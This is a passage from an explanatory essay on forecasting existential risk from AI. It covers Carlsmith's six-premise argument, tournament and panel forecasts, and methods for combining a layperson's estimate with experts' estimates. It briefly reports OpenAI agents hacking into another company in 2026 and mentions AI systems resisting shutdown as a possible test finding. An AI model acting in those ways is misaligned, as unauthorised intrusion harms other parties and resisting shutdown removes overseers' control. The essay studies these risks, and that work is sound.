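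Forecasters cannot be rewarded after the event for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid for accurate forecasts of nearer events and for persuasive arguments. On the long-range questions, they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring. If the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one. But a person can also score well by knowing what the group tends to believe, even if the group is wrong.

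The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because AI systems could permanently take power from humanity without killing that many people.

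Months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Afterwards the Institute asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI exists by 2070. Their median for extinction rose to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption. So most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once such systems exist, which is the subject of Carlsmith's later premises.

Some participants thought the real argument had barely taken place. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody among the people he dealt with who knew much about machine learning. The organisers wanted everyone to work on at least 15 of 59 questions, which left little time for any one disagreement. Many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main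 success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed that person to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematical theory of causation.

Other participants told similar stories. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity can't go extinct unless God decides so. Another remembered people who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But someone who stayed to the end said the best discussions came in the later stages.

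The experts were also an unusual group. About half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the results noticed that the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. That list may have influenced the experts' estimate of 3%.

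McCluskey's account suggests that many participants never heard the best arguments, though a layperson might take the lack of agreement to mean that well-informed people had heard the best arguments on both sides and still disagreed. After the tournament, Scott Alexander lowered his own estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He said that McCluskey's description of the sceptics' arguments was the main reason he didn't lower it further.

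### Scoring the first forecasts

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about results that AI systems achieved. The table shows the probabilities, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, given to the actual outcomes of these four.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
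| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts underestimated it less. They gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The right ratio may not be much above 4 to 1.

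The experts' advantage may also come from a general tendency to expect fast progress. In climate technology, that tendency made experts less accurate. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. These were different experts from those who forecast AI, but people who devote their careers to a technology may often expect too much of it, and AI happened to advance even faster than its experts expected.

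Across all questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, low enough to rank around 97th among 100 tournament participants. A layperson who forecasts without help can therefore expect to do much worse than either group, even apart from how the answer scale changes her numbers.

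The accuracy scores didn't help to identify whose view of the distant future was right. When the Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

One reason may be the kind of question that has been resolved so far. Two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People who tend to expect little change would score well on such questions. The same tendency would mislead them about a sudden change, and part of the disagreement is whether AI will cause one.

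The experts' better record on AI mainly supports their view of premise 1, which is about how soon people can build very capable systems. The superforecasters whom Good Judgment later questioned already gave that premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did, so correcting them on it would not resolve most of their disagreement with him. None of the 38 results shows whether safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones.

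More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The extinction forecasts will never be much use for scoring anyone. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6% chance of surviving to 2100 and AI experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

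### Eight weeks looking for the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community, and 11 "sceptical" ones, nine of them superforecasters. This was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

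Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In odds, the medians still differed by a factor of about 200. Some participants changed their estimates for reasons other than the opposing group's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs cited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

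This time thin argument is a less likely explanation, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The Institute found four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take until AI far exceeds human ability in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for a very advanced system;
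- how well society will respond to the danger.

Only the second of these is close to premise 3. The first belongs to premise 1, and the other two mostly affect premises 4 and 5.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems can act on their own in dangerous ways, for example by resisting attempts to shut them down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so waiting until 2030 probably won't show which side was right.

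The specific disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. Knowing more about neural networks wouldn't settle which starting point is better.

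The groups' forecasts were much closer when the deadline was a thousand years away and the question included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or lasting misery. The sceptics' median on that question was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Several sceptics also said that a risk of about 1% was alarmingly high. So a layperson who takes the sceptics' 0.12% to mean that AI is safe is mistaken, because the figure covers only extinction or a lasting collapse that begins this century.

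### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The table gives each group's answers from spring 2026. The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the others from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

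| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year by which AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Length of task, in hours, that AI will manage at the same success rate by the end of 2026 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
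| Expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters in this panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts do, and on software tasks they expect faster progress. Since summer 2025 they have raised their estimate of AI's impact by 0.39 points, about twice the experts' increase. The panel and the tournament didn't have the same participants, but the difference that made the tournament a reason to trust experts over superforecasters about AI progress has mostly disappeared.

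All three groups may have underestimated AI progress again. When they began answering in April, the best AI system could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

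The experts also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median for such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Even when they assume very fast progress, the experts tend to think this catastrophe probably won't happen. The tournament's AI experts had estimated 12% without assuming fast progress. The difference may be due more to which experts the Institute recruited than to any change in the evidence.

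Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped to score a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Some of their forecasts of test scores were very accurate. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was too low, at 62% against an actual result of 82%.

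They were less accurate about effects outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did so. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are about effects of this kind, so a person's success at predicting test scores is a poor guide to how well she will judge those premises.

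The forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Here too, short-term accuracy didn't show whose longer-term view was better.

### The 2026 incidents and the fourth premise

The panel's 62% is for a major harm event, whose criteria are much easier to meet than premise 4's. A single accident with 50 deaths would count, while premise 4 requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 4 also requires a system that seeks power, but forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires such a system. Finally, premise 4 assumes that the first three premises are true, which the panel's forecasters didn't have to assume.

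The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 are a closer match to premise 4. Carlsmith counts breaking into other people's computers without permission as power-seeking, provided the cause is a problem with the system's objectives. But the agents were running inside OpenAI, while premise 4 is about systems in use in the world, and the damage was far below the premise's trillion-dollar threshold. That threshold is about 48 times the losses from all cyber-enabled crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, which were nearly $21 billion.

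To estimate the frequency of huge incidents from that of small ones, we need to know how quickly incidents become rarer as damage increases. If each tenfold increase in damage makes an incident ten times rarer, we should expect one in every 100,000 incidents that cost at least $10 million to cost at least $1 trillion. If each tenfold increase makes an incident only three times rarer, we should expect about one in 240. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for AI agents, and the rate could change as the systems become more capable.

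Incidents can also make premise 4 less likely by provoking a response. Some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective laws before any catastrophe. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, just after the survey, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on the market.

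Suppose a reader decides that an incident like the OpenAI hack was twice as likely to happen by now if premise 4 is true as if it is false. That would raise Carlsmith's probability for premise 4 from 65% to 79%, and his chain estimate from 5.1% to 6.2%. If she still gives premise 3 a 2% probability, her estimate would rise only from 0.26% to 0.31%. Any effect on premise 3, her lowest number, could change her total more, but the incident is only a failure of today's methods.

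### Asking an AI system

A layperson can also ask an AI system for its estimate. In some forecasting contests, these systems now do as well as the best humans. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which asks about current events (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In another Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

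The Forecasting Research Institute makes the strongest claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In July 2026, several AI systems had scores on ForecastBench, the Institute's own test, that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026), objecting that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally do better in teams. The Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round.

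Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mainly copy prediction markets. When researchers showed one model the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but its objection still matters for AI risk, because a system that is accurate because it copies good market prices has nothing comparable to copy on premise 3.

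AI forecasters also have a weaker record, or none, on the kinds of question in Carlsmith's chain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse when they had to assume that some other event had happened, as every premise after the first requires. Researchers the blog consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Like humans, AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and nobody has been able to test their forecasts over several decades.

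*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 study of 241 models, provides the best evidence on what AI systems answer when people ask about extinction. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A person who asks several chatbots could therefore think that experts broadly agree on 10%.

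The models' explanations give some support to the study's warning that the models repeat published polls, since 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The way companies train the models to behave may also affect their answers. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their ranges. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More expensive models also tend to be more capable, so they may assess the danger better, but the study couldn't establish this.

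A chatbot's 10% is also a probability for the whole outcome, so it doesn't tell a reader how likely premise 3 is. She would do better to ask it for the best evidence for and against the premise, and check the sources it names. The chatbot's explanation will probably be easy to follow, so she should allow for the easiness effect.

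## How to combine one's own estimate with expert estimates

After reading the best evidence she can find on premise 3, a reader still has to reconcile her own 2% with the estimate of the people she trusts most on alignment. Suppose they say 60%, an invented figure between Carlsmith's 40% and the 70% or more that his technical reviewers gave. She could adopt their number, keep hers, or choose one in between.

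### How far to defer

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks people should adopt an expert's view in place of their own reasons, not add it to them. She calls this preemption. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, applies her principle to credences. On this version, a reader who learns that an authority gives premise 3 a probability of 60% should also give it 60%. The reader doesn't have to forget her reasons for 2%, but she shouldn't weigh them against the expert's view. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

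Zagzebski's main argument, which she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if an expert is right more often than you are, overruling the expert will generally make you right less often. She compares this to experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%. Rats learn to pick green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People try to guess when red will come and pick green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

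Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that people could do as well as the rats without setting their other reasons aside, if they gave the expert's word enough weight to always outweigh those reasons. They could do even better by making an exception when the expert is obviously wrong. Zagzebski says that a patient can stop regarding a doctor as an authority if he prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But to see that the dose is absurd, the patient has to use the background knowledge that preemption requires her to set aside. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, as they do on premise 3.

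Lackey would treat experts as advisers. A jury, for example, hears expert witnesses from both sides, weighs their testimony with the other evidence and reaches its own verdict. She adds that a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains the issues better and answers questions more openly. That is true, but the easiness effect is a reason to be careful about choosing an adviser this way.

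Sometimes a layperson knows something the expert doesn't. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't know whether the instructor had considered his calculations. According to *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006), if you defer completely to an adviser, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. Suppose the reader has spent years in product liability and knows how rarely firms release machines they can't vouch for. She should ask what alignment researchers would say about premise 3 if they knew this too. They might lower their 60% a little, but probably not to 2%.

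Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further than Lackey and gives a person's own opinion no extra weight. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, having no reason to favour either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since Adam's opinion doesn't become more reliable by being his own. When one person knows much more, Lewis thinks their shared estimate should be closer to hers, and that someone whose judgment is far less reliable than an expert's should just adopt the expert's estimate.

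Alignment researchers may be biased, since many of them chose the field out of worry, but Lewis argues that a non-technical person who raises this objection would still need to show that her own judgment is better. Bias removes only one of the experts' advantages, and they may still know far more than she does. Even if she could discredit them all, she would have to defer to the next best group, perhaps other machine-learning researchers, before relying on herself.

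Yudkowsky takes the opposite position in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when to trust one's own judgement over that of established institutions. He would spend most of his time on the question itself and less on who is likely to be right about it. He objects that if everyone's opinion counted equally, an atheist would have to average his view with those of the world's believers and become perhaps 80% confident that God exists. Lewis can reply that only experts' opinions count, but somebody has to decide who the experts are, and a believer might choose priests.

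Yudkowsky does sometimes defer. He once spent two months writing a script for a lesson on sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise a lesson first and see what happened. He had explained his reasons, and she had understood them but still disagreed. The script failed, and she was right. After that he became more hesitant to disagree with her.

In the online discussion of his essay, Lewis said that Yudkowsky's position requires that experts are often wrong in ways an outsider could improve on, and that the outsider can reliably tell when they are. The second claim is harder to defend for a reader with no technical training. Yudkowsky says he expects a physicist to know more than he does about photons, and that he gives himself credit for habits of reasoning he has worked on for years. A reader who can't assess evidence about neural networks has no comparable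 reason to trust her own estimate of 2%.

The four views therefore give fairly similar advice on premise 3. According to Worsnip's *Deference to Experts*, including your own judgement is likely to make the result worse if your competence is below a certain level. If the reader is below that level, even an adviser's word should get nearly all the weight. The harder problem is that the experts disagree. Huemer, as Worsnip describes him, would then have her suspend judgement, because a question the experts can't settle is probably too hard for her as well. Suspending judgement would not justify returning to 2%.

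### Keeping two numbers

Anyone who defers to experts should also record what she thought beforehand. EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deferring to other people. An all-things-considered belief can take their views into account. The reader's independent impression of premise 3 is 2%, but her all-things-considered belief may be close to 50%.

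If people report only the estimates they reach after hearing each other's opinions, listeners will count some opinions more than once. Lewis imagines that Beatrice has moved from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, then asks them both. The average of the three people's own impressions (80%, 40% and 40%) is 53%. But if Charlie averages his 40% with the 80% and 60% he hears, he gets 60%, because he counts Adam's opinion both directly and through Beatrice's estimate.

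Too much deference can also make a group less accurate. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a team of five who solve logic problems and answer by majority vote. One member, Violet, is right 90% of the time, and the others are each right 75% of the time. If everyone votes for their own answer and their errors are independent, the team is right about 93% of the time. If everyone copies Violet, it is right 90% of the time. A teammate whose answer differs from Violet's should therefore believe Violet's answer but vote for their own.

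The result depends on the teammates being fairly good at logic. If Violet were right 99% of the time and the others only 60%, the team would be right 82% of the time by voting independently, so the others should copy her. A poll of laypeople on premise 3 may be more like this second team.

A reader who commented on *In defence of epistemic modesty* ran a simulation in which people guessed a cow's weight one after another, each combining their own observation with the crowd's average so far. The more people relied on the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Individual guesses were most accurate when the average made up about 78% of each guess. That figure depends on how the simulation works, but the simulation shows that deferring enough to maximize one's own accuracy may make the group less accurate.

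### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

When the superforecasters gave Carlsmith's whole argument a 1% probability, compared with his original 5%, he moved somewhat toward their estimate, but not far. He hadn't found the arguments in their written reviews very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how much to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

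The first reason is open to doubt, as Carlsmith partly acknowledges, because good forecasters may be better at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, and this skill might not show in what they write. It's also a weaker reason for a layperson than for Carlsmith. He had studied the subject closely enough to write a long report on it, so his not being persuaded is some evidence that the arguments are weak. A layperson may be unpersuaded by an argument about neural networks only because she doesn't know enough to judge it.

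The third reason is sound up to a point. He says that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so their lower numbers had to make him at least somewhat less confident. But a result he expected should move him less than a surprising one. Suppose he started at 5% and thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would be less worried than he was. If the opposite result would have raised his estimate to 7%, this one should lower it only to 4.5%, because 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 7% = 5%. Otherwise he could have predicted which way he would move, and should have moved already. If he had thought the two results equally likely, the same reasoning would lower his estimate to 3%.

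This also means his 5% was only partly an independent impression, so averaging it with the superforecasters' 1% counts part of the sceptics' view twice.

### Two ways to average

Write *e* for the experts' probability, *q* for the reader's own, and *w* for the weight she gives the experts, between 0 and 1. The weighted average is

pooled probability = w × e + (1 − w) × q.

If experts estimate 60%, a lay person estimates 10%, and the expert estimate gets a weight of 0.8, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

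She can also average the log-odds and then convert the result back to a probability:

pooled log-odds = w × ln(e/(1−e)) + (1 − w) × ln(q/(1−q)).

The log-odds of 60% are 0.41 and those of 10% are −2.20. The weighted average is −0.12, which corresponds to 47%.

The two rules hardly differ here, but they give very different results when the lay estimate is extreme.

| Lay estimate (experts at 60%, weight 0.8) | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
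|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 2% | 48% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 26% |
| 1 in 30 million | 48% | 4% |

Suppose a non-technical person gives the experts' estimate of 60% a weight of 0.8 and her own estimate a weight of 0.2. If she averages the probabilities, the experts contribute 0.8 × 60% = 48%, so the result can't fall below 48%. If she averages the log-odds, each tenfold cut in an already small estimate of her own lowers the combined log-odds by about 0.46 (in natural logs). A low enough estimate can therefore outweigh the experts', and an estimate of zero makes the result zero.

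Which rule to use depends on what the numbers mean. The ordinary average makes sense if she thinks there is an 80% chance that the experts are right and a 20% chance that she is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it for someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust. The ordinary average of those is 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. The choice matters for Carlsmith's argument because his own overall estimate later rose above 10%, while the superforecasters said 1%.

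Averaging log-odds makes more sense if each probability summarises evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets the result as an average of the experts' evidence. This rule also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose everyone learns a fact that is twice as likely if premise 3 is false as if it is true, which halves their odds on the premise. The experts go from 60% to 43% and the layperson from 10% to 5%. The weighted average of their new probabilities is 35%, but if she pools before updating, she gets 50%, and halving those odds gives 33%. With log-odds she gets 31% in either order.

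Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that the ordinary average can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. This is a serious objection when everyone has evidence. But a layperson's 0.1% usually isn't based on evidence, and she might have written 2% on another form. With averaged log-odds, writing 0.1% instead of 2% would still lower the combined estimate from 39% to 26%. So the ordinary average is safer for combining her estimate with the experts' when hers is much lower.

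The ordinary average is less safe when her number is much higher than the experts'. If they say 1% and she says 99.9%, the ordinary average is 21%, while averaging log-odds gives 9%. Neither rule can correct for a carelessly chosen number, so a person who arrives at an extreme number in either direction should first ask what evidence would justify it.

### Choosing the weights

A weight of 0.8 on the experts' estimate implies that their typical error is half the layperson's, if errors are independent and neither side tends to be too high or too low. Under those conditions, statisticians weight each estimate in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error, so half the error means four times the weight, or 0.8 against 0.2. If the experts' typical error is a tenth of the layperson's, their weight is 0.99. Few people could say how large their errors on premise 3 are, but a reader who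 thinks the experts are far more than twice as accurate should give them more than 0.8.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for measuring experts' accuracy when they estimate risks such as the failure of a dam. The experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. They give a range for each answer, and they get more weight if the true values fall inside their ranges about as often as they claim and the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Some experts do so badly that they get no weight.

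Suitable test questions are hard to find for premise 3. Organisers could ask alignment researchers to predict how the next generation of models will behave in safety tests. But accuracy on near-term AI questions has so far been little help in judging whose long-run estimates are right, so accurate predictions would be only modest evidence about premise 3.

Even a well-weighted average can be too cautious. Suppose two doctors each think a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection. Each then sees the result of an independent test and moves to 70%. Averaging gives 70%, but together the doctors have more evidence than either has alone. Each test multiplied the odds by 7/3, so both together give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. Forecasters allow for this by extremising, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1 (2 in this example).

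The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues found that extremising made real forecasts more accurate, with the best multiplier between about 1.2 and 3.9. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5, for example, turns 60% into 65% and 5% into 1.2%. *Aggregating forecasts* cites the same work as empirical support for averaging log-odds.

The doctors' average needed extremising because they had seen different tests. If both had seen the same test, 70% would have been right. Alignment researchers read the same papers and study similar models, so a reader has little reason to extremise their average for premise 3. Extremising also pushes every estimate away from 50%. If the doctors had started at 5% because the infection is rare, and each had moved to 20% after seeing a different test, their combined estimate should be higher than 20%, but extremising would lower it.

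### When twenty experts count as two

Averaging more people's estimates helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Lewis gives the example of guessing how many sweets are in a jar. The average of 100 independent guesses has a typical error a tenth as large as that of a single guess. But experts who share training, data and colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their estimates helps less.

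Suppose each of *n* experts has the same typical error, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As more join, the number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand experts never count as more than two. With a correlation of 0.1, the 20 experts count as about seven.

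Nobody has measured the correlation among alignment researchers' errors on premise 3. It is probably between 0 and 1, since the researchers read one another's work but also check it. Worsnip points out that a second expert's opinion adds some weight as long as it is at least partly independent of the first's.

By this formula, if researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding nineteen researchers to the first is equivalent to adding about 0.9 of an independent expert. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs would therefore help slightly more. A reader who has already heard from several alignment researchers may learn more from someone who trains large models for a living and formed their view of premise 3 in a different way than from another alignment researcher.

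Correlation between the experts' errors also affects how much weight she should give her own estimate. If each expert were only as accurate as she is, 20 experts with independent errors would deserve 95% of the weight. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their share would fall to 66%. But if each expert's typical error were also half hers, their share would be 88% even with that correlation. These shares assume that her own errors are independent of theirs. If her impression comes mostly from an article that quoted the same researchers, she doesn't have a separate estimate to contribute.

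### Pooling premises or conclusions

When an argument depends on several premises, a reader can combine the experts' probabilities for each premise and then multiply, or multiply each expert's probabilities and then combine the results. Suppose one expert gives two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Both experts conclude that there is a 9% chance that both premises are true. But if the reader averages their probabilities for each premise first, she gets 50% for each and 25% for both, which both experts think is much too high.

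Christian List and Philip Pettit studied the same problem for yes-or-no votes and called it the discursive dilemma. For example, three judges might have to decide whether a builder owes a customer money, which he does if he signed a contract and broke it. The first judge thinks the builder did both. The second thinks he signed the contract but didn't break it. The third thinks he didn't sign it, but that his work would have broken it. Two of the three judges accept each premise, so the builder loses if the court votes on the premises separately. He wins if it votes directly on the conclusion, because only the first judge thinks he owes the money.

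Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared how often voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion reach the right verdict. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 60% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises reaches the right verdict 42% of the time and voting on the conclusion 30%. If only one is true, voting on the conclusion does better, at 85% compared with 77%. Voting on the conclusion is biased towards "no" because a judge accepts a true conclusion only if he accepts both premises, which happens 36% of the time. In a court of 101 such judges, a vote on the premises would accept a true conclusion about 96% of the time, while a vote on the conclusion would almost never accept it.

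Bovens and Rabinowicz found that voting on the premises is always better than voting on the conclusion at reaching the right answer for the right reasons, and usually better at reaching the right answer at all. Their results are about votes, and an expert's probability conveys more information than a yes-or-no vote. But the results show why it can help to combine opinions on each premise before drawing the conclusion, since the court can still use a judge's opinion on one premise when he is wrong about the other.

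The case for pooling by premise is stronger when each expert specializes in a different premise. The two experts who concluded 9% each rated one premise at 90% and the other at 10%, but in opposite order. If each specializes in the premise he rated at 90%, the reader should mostly use the 90% figures, which multiply to 81%. If each specializes in the premise he rated at 10%, she should mostly use the 10% figures, which multiply to 1%. The experts' shared conclusion of 9% could be far too low or far too high, because each reached it by guessing about a premise outside his field.

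Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, develop a method that first pools the probabilities of basic claims, then uses them to constrain the probabilities of claims derived from them. Pettigrew (2022) considers groups whose members have opinions about different claims. For example, a security specialist who has no opinion on premise 3 could still contribute an estimate for premise 4.

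Pooling by premise loses the connection between each person's answers when the same people have judged the whole chain. Specialists can also forget to assume the earlier premises. For example, a defence expert might give premise 5 a low number because he doesn't believe that AI systems will ever cause serious damage, even though his estimate should take that damage as given. So a reader should pool by premise where experts are specialised, and keep each expert's numbers together where they depend on a single view of AI.

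### A chain worked from start to end

Ruth, an invented reader, spent twenty years planning for floods and blackouts at a county council and has no technical training. Before looking up anyone else's estimates, she writes down a rough probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. The six probabilities multiply to 0.11%.

She then chooses an expert number and a weight for each premise. For premise 1 she uses 90%, above the superforecasters' 80%, because AI agents have improved so much since 2023. For premise 2 she uses their 90%, but gives it only half the weight because she has a fair idea of what employers will pay for. For premise 3 she uses the invented 60%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree widely on premises 4 and 5, so she uses the midpoint of their numbers, but gives it only half the weight on premise 5 because she knows something about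 how a country copes when its systems fail. She keeps her own number for premise 6 because it is an ethical question, and Worsnip notes that philosophers disagree about whether people should defer on those at all.

| Premise | Ruth's impression | Experts' number | Weight on experts | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build by 2070 | 70% | 90% | 0.9 | 88% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.5 | 85% |
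| 3. Alignment is much harder | 2% | 60% | 0.8 | 48.4% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 50% | 45% | 0.8 | 46% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 20% | 22.5% | 0.5 | 21.3% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | none | 0 | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.11%** | | | **3.4%** |

Her estimate for the whole chain has risen about thirtyfold, and the change in premise 3 accounts for a factor of 24. If she had averaged log-odds throughout, premise 3 would have been 39% and the product 2.7%.

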